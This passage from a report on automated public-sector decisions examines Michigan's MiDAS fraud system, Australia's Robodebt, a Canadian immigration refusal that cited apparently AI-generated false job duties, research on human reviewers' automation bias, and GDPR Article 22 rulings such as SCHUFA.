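3. If no answer arrived in time, the system found that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.
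4. It issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest. It then had tax refunds intercepted, and if those did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

The system followed "logic trees", branching rules the agency had written in advance. Fraud requires intent, which the program could not determine.

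The questionnaire made people less likely to reply. A consulting company, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to explain the accusation, state the possible penalties and make clear that a reply was required. The agency's new questionnaire gave no facts about the accusation, and it dropped the old one's warning that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

CSG had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, but the agency did not require this. Some of the company's other advice worked against claimants. It wanted to reduce the number of answers that led to a finding of no fraud, and to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. That reluctance had been an informal safeguard, much like the Seattle official's willingness to waive a survey.

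Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013 and chose to receive email alerts. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She said she never saw it. A year later the agency used MiDAS to find that she had committed fraud, on the ground that she had not replied. It demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its online letters unread, because she was no longer claiming benefits. That was careless, but it was not evidence of whether she had lied to the agency a year earlier.

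### How often was MiDAS wrong?

When the agency reviewed its own decisions, it found that 93 percent of the fraud findings in the first batch were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). That batch included more than 20,000 cases that the computer had handled alone (Associated Press, 2017).

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 49,910 people. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the program had made by itself, and 44 percent of the 22,589 findings in cases that the program had started and then referred to an investigator. In total, they reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 findings, or 70 percent.

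Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not meant to commit fraud. In other cases the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person had not earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits. So the 85 percent measures wrong accusations of fraud, and the program was right about the overpayment much more often than that figure might suggest. Its worst mistake was to infer fraud from the discrepancy and the missing reply.

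The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the lower rate for referred cases doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors. Staff could also use the program's logic trees to make fraud findings. The records also don't always show clearly who decided a case. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided another claimant's case, that of Kristen Mendyk. But the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, appeared beside each change in her file, and the changes were seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

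Nobody had appealed any of the 62,784 reviewed findings. Only 4,955 cases from the period, about 7 percent of the total, had ended in an appeal. An agency that took the lack of appeals as a sign of accuracy would have thought MiDAS was working well.

### Refunds, lawsuits and a partial answer from the courts

In an early lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review its findings. Michigan's legislature later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified. By February 2019 the state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The average refund was about $520, though some people had lost thousands.

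The refunds did not cover other losses, and claimants sued for damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The court was deciding whether the claim could go ahead, so it assumed the claimants' allegations were true.

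In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, the first claimant named in that case, that he owed $19,910. He protested online before the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It then looked at the information he had sent, and in September it declared its own findings void and returned his money.

The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people were to share the money and get back more than the agency had taken (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The claimants' lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people who had suffered a traumatic life event because of the accusation would receive substantially more.

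In a separate federal lawsuit, an appeals court ruled in June 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune because existing law had not clearly prohibited the questionnaires and notices. The court did not decide whether they violated due process. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the judges stressed that the remaining claimants had 30 days to protest, several levels of appeal, and months or years before they lost any money. Four claimants settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

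### Australia filled gaps with averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and affected an estimated 450,000 people. Centrelink, which pays social security benefits, compared the income people had reported to it with tax office records. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out the claimants' allegations that Centrelink notified people of the difference, asked them to check, confirm or update their employment income, and then told them they had been overpaid and owed a debt.

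Many of these debts relied on averaging. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but Centrelink often had no evidence of when a person had earned the money, so it spread the tax office's total evenly across fortnights. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging the total over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while receiving benefits.

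Old payslips would have revealed the mistake. The settlement distinguishes debts that Centrelink calculated from averages, debts it later recalculated in another way, and debts it based on information people supplied in response to the notice. Someone who no longer had payslips from several years earlier therefore risked keeping a debt based on averages. Michigan's rule went further by treating a failure to respond as evidence of dishonesty. Michigan also had a form of averaging, since CSG had advised the agency to spread earnings evenly if the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

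People paid the debts themselves, or the government recovered them by using debt collectors and taking tax refunds. Some went without food, and some died by suicide, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (The New Daily, 2026). Under the settlement, people who were close to someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt materially contributed to the death.

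The Australian court proceedings concerned the method itself, so they did not produce an error rate comparable to Michigan's 85 percent. A person could still owe money even if the method was wrong, and the settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had recovered.

In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first Robodebt settlement of A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the government also agreed not to pursue invalid debts and consented to declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement*, 2025).

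Evidence from that inquiry led claimants to challenge the first settlement as too low. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme illegal and immoral, though the settlement contains no admission of liability. The New Daily puts the programme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

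About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement. After the litigation funder's proposed commission and other deductions, about A$404 million would remain, or roughly A$3,200 each if every registered person is eligible, but payments will vary widely. The lawyers proposed fixed payments of A$350 to A$1,750, while people with serious losses could ask for an individual assessment. The first fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some people will be paid more than a decade after the first notices.

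### Who fails to answer?

People who don't read the letter's language well, have a disability, lack a lawyer or move often are probably the least able to meet a short deadline. The evidence from the Michigan and Australian records is stronger for some of these groups than for others.

The most direct evidence concerns letters sent to old addresses. MiDAS sent Mendyk's questionnaire and fraud findings to a house where she no longer lived. The agency collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages, although several of its letters came back as undeliverable between 2014 and 2016, including its October 2016 reconsideration of her case. She accepted that it was her job to keep her address up to date, and said she had reported her wages incorrectly by mistake. She eventually signed a court settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70.

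In 2019 Michigan asked the public to help find about 500 people who still hadn't claimed their refunds. An agency can't assume that people received its accusations when it is unable to reach them to pay refunds.

Electronic notices can also go unseen. Cahoo's email alert told her to look in a separate online account, which she had no reason to visit after her benefits ended. Yet people who chose electronic notices had four fewer days to answer than people who chose paper.

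There is less evidence on legal help. Cahoo learned the full amount of her debt only after a lawyer raised the possibility of bankruptcy and she checked her credit report. A lawyer might have explained the questionnaire to her a year earlier, but her case alone can't show how much difference representation makes.

The argument about language and disability rests mostly on common sense. Michigan's summary of its review does not break down the results by either. The ACT's fee document begins with phone numbers for interpreters and for people with hearing or speech impairments, and offers other formats to people who have difficulty with standard print. Arranging that help takes up some of the time applicants have to reply. An agency could test how much this matters by comparing the reply rate of applicants who had asked for an interpreter or a different format with that of everyone else.

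Even to get Robodebt compensation, people had to answer a notice. Group members who did not register by 6 March 2026, or by the late deadline of 15 May, will receive nothing. A person who missed the original notice because of a change of address could easily have missed this one too. There were 125,000 registrations and 450,000 people affected, but these figures don't give a response rate because some people in the class action were not entitled to claim.

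### How far do these cases apply to applications?

Agencies using MiDAS and Robodebt accused people of owing money, whereas a deficiency letter concerns something the applicant has asked for, so applicants are probably more likely to answer. Someone waiting for a building permit has a reason to check the portal, while the federal claimants in Michigan had all stopped receiving benefits before the agency flagged their cases. The consequences also differ, because an applicant whose permit lapses can often file again, while a finding of fraud leaves a person with a debt and a penalty.

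Neither case shows how often current AI makes mistakes. The federal court described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and Robodebt's averages were simple arithmetic. A modern model might read a payslip or a site plan far more accurately, but it would still produce wrong refusals if the procedure treated a missing reply as proof that the applicant had no good answer.

That part of the design carries over to applications. A lapse rule doesn't accuse the applicant of anything, but it also treats the objection as correct if the applicant doesn't reply. The Michigan review found that most of the unanswered accusations were wrong. The proportion would surely be different for missing signatures or site plans, but an agency that closes files when applicants don't reply can't know it without checking some of those files.

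### Is a letter with a long deadline nearly harmless?

Supporters of automatic letters can reply that the solution is to give people more time. If applicants have several months to answer and keep their original filing date, an unfounded objection requires little more than an email from them. The federal appeals court gave some weight to a similar point, noting the 30-day protest period and the long delay before the Michigan claimants lost any money.

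More time helps people who know about the letter. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 letters, of which 80 contain only unfounded objections. If the deadline is 14 days and 90 percent of recipients answer in time, 8 sound applications lapse. If the deadline is 90 days and 98 percent answer in time, 1 or 2 lapse.

But more time did not help Cahoo, whose finding came a year after the questionnaire, or Mendyk, whose mail went to the wrong house. An agency can reduce this problem by trying another way to reach the applicant when a letter is returned or an online notice remains unopened, and by reopening the file if the applicant responds late for a good reason. MiDAS notices did not mention that claimants could appeal late for good cause.

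The applicant's reply must also have an effect. Bauserman met his deadline and still lost his tax refund, because the collection went ahead before anyone had considered his protest. The applicant risks much less if a reply suspends the deadline until a person has read it. That person also needs the authority to withdraw the objection. Otherwise, the owner of the Seattle basement would still have had to buy a pointless survey, even with 90 days to do it instead of 14.

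A wrong letter can also harm an applicant by delaying a decision. A homeowner planning an extension for next summer can wait two months for an official to withdraw a mistaken request, but someone who needs a benefit to pay this month's rent can't, even if the agency eventually pays in full from the original filing date. A long cure period helps that applicant only if the agency answers quickly or makes provisional payments in the meantime.

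## Does a human check before sending prevent wrong letters?

An agency can try to prevent wrong letters by having an official check each one before it goes out. Canada's immigration department says it did this with a refusal it sent in late February 2026. The applicant, Kémy Adé, is a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario, and had applied for permanent residence about a year earlier.

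Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused Adé permanent residence because her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The letter listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming and troubleshooting. Adé had never done any of this, and her application did not mention it. The Toronto Star broke the story in March, and Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) relays its report in detail.

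In a disclaimer at the bottom of the letter, IRCC disclosed that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application. It also assured Adé that a human officer had verified all the generated content, according to Powell (2026) in *When AI gets it wrong*. IRCC said in the same disclaimer that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend the decision, according to the Star's report, quoted by haroldbasset in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*.

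Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not comprehend how any human being could have made this decision. He asked for reconsideration, and IRCC reopened the file. The published accounts don't report a final decision.

They also don't establish where the electrical duties came from. Vukelic believes that the AI hallucinated them (produced plausible but false text), but someone could also have pasted them in from another applicant's file. Either way, an officer who compared one paragraph of the letter with her application would have seen the mistake.

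### What Canada's rule covers

None of IRCC's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal to an officer, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note for the minister dated two weeks before Adé's letter. The systems can approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications, and officers deal with the rest. IRCC teaches officers that the lack of an automatic approval is not in itself a reason to refuse an application.

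The rule on generative AI is less clear. In November 2024 the government told Parliament that IRCC used no "external" generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications (openparliament.ca, 2024). The 2026 briefing drops the word "external" and states that IRCC does not allow generative AI tools in support of such decisions. Yet it also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses of the technology and describes an internal chatbot, launched in early 2026, that helps employees with writing, summarising and analysis.

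These statements are consistent only if a summary does not count as part of the decision. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* classes creating summaries as a low-risk administrative task outside the decision-making process. But an officer who reads a summary instead of the documents bases the decision on that summary. If it describes a biologist as an electrician, the officer will refuse her, and IRCC can still truthfully say that a human made the decision.

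IRCC has kept to this position since the case became public. It told the Star that a human officer made the decision and that generative AI played no role in it. On 14 April, a senator asked what would stop AI hallucinations from harming qualified applicants. Pierre Moreau, who represents the government in the Senate, answered that AI helped sort files but made no decisions, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). IRCC later confirmed to Alota, in *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle*, that AI generates summaries for officers, and said refusals follow a full human review. It also told New Canadian Media, in *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that officers may not use generative AI tools when deciding an application.

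These answers all concern who made the decision, not how an officer could verify a list of duties that the applicant had never performed. The strategy does commit staff to rigorously validating AI-generated information against reliable sources. Under the strategy, AI is also expected to help verify whether applications are complete, with officers checking the outcome, so the quality of the officers' checks will matter for deficiency letters too.

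### Why people miss errors they are supposed to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this bias leads people to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. An officer with automation bias might therefore sign a letter with an unfounded objection, or overlook a deficiency because the system passed the file.

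Researchers observed this deference long before generative AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Deference can also fade. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits.

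Checking a mostly reliable system is dull, and people are bad at staying alert when they rarely find errors. Officials may also lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out. Some follow the computer to limit their own responsibility, because they can blame it if the letter turns out to be wrong but have to explain themselves if they overrule it.

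### Do officials follow advice that fits a prejudice?

Officials may also show selective adherence, accepting a system's advice when it matches a stereotype and doubting it otherwise. In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both biases in three experiments, run before generative AI was in common use.

Participants in the first experiment saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The algorithm's prediction was no more persuasive than the expert's, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. However, participants could still have given too much weight to bad advice from either source.

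The second experiment repeated the test and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. They suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no results from civil servants before the scandal to compare with, and the officials may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

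If selective adherence occurs in practice, a human check could reduce the number of wrong letters but spread them less equally among applicants. Suppose a system raises the same weak objection against two applicants. An officer who trusts one of them might look at that applicant's documents and withdraw the objection, but sign the letter to the other. Sending both letters automatically would at least have treated the applicants alike.

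Canada has reason to take this risk seriously. According to New Canadian Media, a parliamentary committee examined in 2022 why study permit approval rates had fallen as low as 27 percent for French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. The approval rates reflect the whole process, so we can't tell from them whether officers followed automated advice selectively. No one has done a comparable independent review of IRCC's newer triage system.

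### What newer experiments add

Recent experiments suggest that overreliance depends heavily on who is checking and under what conditions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. If those trials include some in which the AI was right, the share of wrong advice that people followed was higher than these percentages.

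Either figure would be encouraging for an agency, because it would mean that reviewers stop most wrong letters. But the experiment tested only whether people accept bad advice, not whether they overlook something the AI leaves out, and its participants had no backlog of applications to clear.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure appeared to increase the influence of the AI's prediction on the final judgement. People with more professional experience relied on the AI less, which protects them from bad advice but may also lead them to ignore good advice. Reliance rose with people's confidence in their decisions, so an officer's certainty about a letter is weak evidence that the officer checked it.

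*Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people who, much like an officer checking letters, had to judge answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. The paper concludes that meaningfully helping such people is hard. An officer who is warned that the system makes mistakes still does not know which of the day's two hundred letters contains one.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

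Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises his view as being that these policies function as rubber stamps in practice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do what this condition requires, because they defer to bad advice and reject good advice.
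3. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it makes a faulty system look acceptable.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who signed, and the people who chose the system escape it.

Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it.

Michigan's experience supports the second step, because the agency later reversed 44 percent of the findings even in the fraud cases that MiDAS referred to investigators. Adé's case illustrates the third step, because when IRCC was asked about a false statement, it pointed to the human who had approved it.

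### Replies to Green

People do catch errors in some real settings. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a US child-welfare service whose staff saw a computed risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though overruling certain recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family, an advantage an officer working from a summary doesn't have.

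This finding weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it is consistent with Green's demand for evidence, because one service with good information and attentive staff does not show that an immigration office will do equally well. The experiments above support a similar conclusion. If time pressure and experience change how much people rely on AI, an agency can improve its checks but can't assume they work.

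Even a weak human check is better than none if the agency would otherwise have sent the letters automatically. If an officer catches one wrong letter in ten, that one applicant is better off. But this does not answer Green if the agency could only get permission to use the system by promising human review. In that case, the promise exposed applicants to errors they would not otherwise have faced. Canada's rule is closer to this case, because the government relies on the officer's role when it defends the tools to Parliament.

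*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects to how both sides frame the problem, because research on oversight usually focuses more on the official who uses the system than on the person the decision affects. An applicant who receives a deficiency letter needs a careful officer, but also needs to know the basis for the objection and how to answer it.

### Two minutes per file

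A real check takes time. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal IRCC figures suggest officers spend under two minutes reviewing each application for temporary residence, such as a visitor visa or study permit. Her claim does not cover permanent residence applications like Adé's.

At 240 words a minute, an officer can read about 480 words in two minutes, roughly one page. That is not enough time to read an application form, bank statements and an employer's letter carefully. But if four in five files are routine and take one minute each, officers could spend six minutes on each of the others and still average two minutes. Time spent on files that end in a refusal or an objection is the relevant figure for wrong letters, and an agency could publish it separately.

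Ziaie Moayyed also argues that officers look for reasons to refuse once a system has flagged a file as high-risk. This fits the research on automation bias, but her direct evidence is thin, since she has seen risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. To guard against this, IRCC does not send results from its tool for finding fraud patterns directly to the officers who decide individual applications. It also uses a two-step human process so that nobody refuses an application merely because a system flagged it.

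People outside the department have trouble telling whether a review took place. Mario Bellissimo, another immigration lawyer, described a case to Daily Hive in which the refusal reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. Michigan's records show a similar pattern, with changes made seconds apart. The matching timestamps are suspicious, but software that saves an officer's decision and reasons together would also produce them. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes how IRCC's Chinook tool, which does not use AI, helps officers review information, organise files and prepare reasons.

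Some applicants have tried to infer a tool's role from the wording of a letter. *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026) describes a 2021 court case in which a woman argued that IRCC's reasons for refusing her a study permit were contradictory, peculiar and even inhuman. Wording is weak evidence, though, because an officer using standard paragraphs can sound just as mechanical. A log of which documents the officer opened, and for how long, would be much better evidence.

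### What the officer sees

An officer can't verify a statement without seeing what it is based on. An officer who has only a summary and a draft letter can check whether the two agree, but both may contain the same mistake. The two documents in Adé's case could have matched. Bellissimo (2026) argues more broadly that case summaries, risk indicators and refusal templates all shape how information reaches the officer, even if none of them makes the decision.

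The simplest remedy is to show each objection next to the passage or document behind it. If an objection is based on the claim that an applicant builds robot panels, the officer should see the line in her employer's letter where the system found this. If there is no such line, the officer will notice at once. If the objection is that something is missing, the system should list the documents it searched, since a survey may be in the file under another name.

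A human check can also catch legal sources that don't exist. A Canadian judge found that an adjudicator had relied on a "phantom" citation in removing a man's refugee status (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*). Wherever the citation came from, anyone who tried to open it before issuing the decision would have found that it did not exist.

An officer can also look through the application and note what is missing before opening the system's draft letter. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that this reduces overreliance in experiments, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't force them to do it. It also loses much of the time the system saves, because the officer does the whole check by hand. An agency might therefore reserve it for refusals and for objections that could have serious consequences for the applicant.

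### Authority to say no

An officer who finds an error also needs the authority to withdraw the letter, as Seattle's staff had when they waived the basement survey. But authority is not enough if using it harms the officer's career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes it a condition of real oversight that overruling the system should not harm the career of an official who has a target for the number of cases completed. Such targets can penalise careful work without anyone intending it. An officer who is expected to finish a file every two minutes, and spends ten minutes calling an applicant about a doubtful objection, falls four files behind, whereas signing the letter takes a few seconds.

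Michigan's consultants wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud. An agency that wants officers to really check letters has to tolerate some hesitation, and should count a withdrawn objection as completed work. It should also tell officers plainly that they may overrule the system, and train them on cases the system is known to get wrong.

Making officers accountable to the applicant may also help. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, and direct contact with those affected might have a similar effect. A letter could include the name and phone number of the officer who approved it, which would also give the applicant someone to call. However, an officer who fears complaints might then withdraw valid objections.

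An agency can test its human check by adding drafts with known errors to the officers' queue, while making sure that none of them is sent. The share that officers catch directly measures how well the check works. Without such a test, a low rate of overruled letters could mean either that the system is accurate or that officers aren't checking the drafts.

### When is the check worth its cost?

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 letters, 80 of which contain only unfounded objections, and an officer's time costs $60 an hour. The table compares a quick look with a proper check. The share of wrong letters that officers catch is assumed in both cases.

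| | Quick look | Proper check |
|---|---|---|
| Time per letter | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share of wrong letters caught | 10% | 75% |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Wrong letters stopped | 8 | 60 |
| Wrong letters still sent | 72 | 20 |
| Cost per wrong letter stopped | $250 | $167 |

On these numbers, the proper check costs five times as much in total but less for each wrong letter it stops. It is worth the money if the average wrong letter costs the applicant and the agency more than $167 combined. An unnecessary survey easily costs more than that, as does a lapse that loses a filing date. A mistaken request for a signature probably costs less if the applicant can reply in two minutes and faces no deadline.

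If the system were more accurate, with only 10 wrong letters in 1,000, the proper check would stop seven or eight of them, at a cost of about $1,300 each. Officers might also catch a smaller share, since they would see an error only once in a hundred letters. It would then make more sense to concentrate checks on refusals, objections with short deadlines, and unusual applications that the rules may not fit.

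Human review also delays letters. If drafts wait three weeks for an officer, the 920 applicants with real defects learn about them three weeks later, and the agency loses much of the speed that led it to automate. It can avoid some of this delay by sending the list of possible defects at once as advice and having an officer check it before any deadline starts.

When an officer spends two minutes on a summary and falls behind whenever he questions one, his review is little more than a signature. It may still matter legally, because some protections in European and British data protection law depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. For the applicant, it can be worse than no check if the letter presents it as verification. Adé knew she had never built a robot panel, but an applicant whose letter contained a less obvious error, such as a misread date or a misapplied rule, might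 believe an officer had looked into it and give up.

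## When do European and British law limit automatic letters?

The broadest European limit on automatic letters is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

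An agency might argue that a deficiency letter is only a step towards a later decision, but that argument works only for some letters.

### One pension claim, three letters

Suppose a woman in an EU country claims a state pension online, and software alone handles her claim. The state pays the pension from the date of a complete claim. She might receive one of three letters:

1. A request for a missing page of her employment record.
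2. A rejection for incompleteness, which closes the claim. She can file again, but under the new date.
3. A refusal, on the ground that she has not paid contributions for long enough.

The refusal falls under Article 22. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines that give the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect.

The rejection for incompleteness probably falls under it too, even though nobody has considered the merits. If the pension is €900 a month and she needs two months to refile, she loses €1,800 she would otherwise have been entitled to. The case would be much weaker if she could refile the same afternoon and keep her original filing date.

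The request for a missing page is harder to classify. If the claim stays open until she answers, the letter doesn't change her rights. But if the software closes the claim after 14 days without a reply, the agency can argue that she could have avoided the loss by replying, while she can argue that the letter decided the outcome because nobody looked at the objection again before the file closed.

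Her argument seems stronger if we treat the request and the closure as one process. The closure has a legal effect, and no person took part in it. An agency could therefore send the request automatically and have an official review the file before closing it. The official would need to check whether the page was really missing, not just whether the 14 days had passed.

### Exceptions, and the rights that come with them

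Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Public agencies mostly need the second exception. A pension claim is not a contract, and someone who depends on the pension can't freely refuse consent. So an agency that wants to reject claims automatically usually needs legislation that allows it.

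An organisation that relies on a contract or consent for an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions authorised by legislation, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has interpreted that exception as requiring the same minimum. A law that permitted automatic rejections but gave applicants no way to reach an official would not meet that minimum.

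An organisation can base a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A disability benefit claim would often involve such data.

*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, describes the rule as a prohibition in principle that applies even if no applicant invokes it. An agency in Michigan's position could not defend its automatic findings by pointing out that hardly anyone had appealed them.

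### When a preparatory step is itself a decision

The prohibition comes from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores usually known as SCHUFA. It was the first time the Court interpreted Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had rejected OQ's loan application after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but called the factors and their weights a trade secret.

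SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. On that view, OQ could get no explanation from either, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. The Court closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

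Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency as well as the lender must therefore comply with Article 22.

The same reasoning could apply to completeness checks. Suppose a pension agency hires a company whose software marks 1,000 claims as incomplete, and officials then close 990 of them. The agency seems to be drawing strongly on the company's result, so the result may count as a decision even though an official signed each closure. The argument would be much weaker if officials had overturned 300 of the software's findings. The Court did not set a percentage, and a high rate of agreement could also mean that the software is accurate. Evidence of what the officials looked at would help to settle how much they relied on it.

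There are two reasons to be cautious about applying SCHUFA to deficiency letters. First, SCHUFA involved two organisations, and the Court was worried that neither would have to explain the score. That concern doesn't arise when a single agency runs the check and closes the file, because it holds all the information. Second, the lender's refusal followed directly from the score, whereas an applicant who receives a deficiency letter may still be able to correct the defect. Even after SCHUFA, a court could reasonably treat an ordinary request for a document as preparation for a decision.

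### The right to an explanation

People subject to decisions under Article 22 can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) concerns how much information they should get. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet did not give her an adequate explanation.

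The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation in detail would not be enough.

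That kind of explanation suits a rejected pension claim well. If the agency tells the woman that it counted 57 months of contributions and that 60 would have been enough, she knows to look for three missing months. She may find that the register left out a summer job for which she still has the payslips. A letter that only cites the section on minimum contributions would not help her find the error.

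An organisation can't withhold information about its method simply by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the trade secret against the person's right to the information. If an agency buys its software, the vendor's wish for confidentiality would not automatically justify withholding the information.

This right may not help an applicant facing a short deadline. The GDPR gives an organisation a month to answer a request for information, and up to two months more if the request is complex. An applicant with 14 days to correct a deficiency could ask for an explanation on the first day and receive it after the claim had lapsed. The explanation is useful in such cases only if the letter includes it or the agency suspends the deadline until it replies.

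### Companies have to look elsewhere

The GDPR protects natural persons, so a company can't use Article 22 to contest a letter about its own application. If a homeowner and a property development company both received an automatic rejection for a missing survey, only the homeowner could invoke Article 22. A sole trader is a natural person and is covered, even when the application concerns the business.

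This excludes many of the letters that agencies find easiest to automate, such as those about company filings and chemical registrations. An unfounded objection may hurt a company as badly as an individual, as ECHA's withdrawal of a seven-year-old registration suggests. The company has to rely on the law that governs the application, or on general administrative law, which usually protects companies and individuals alike.

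### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

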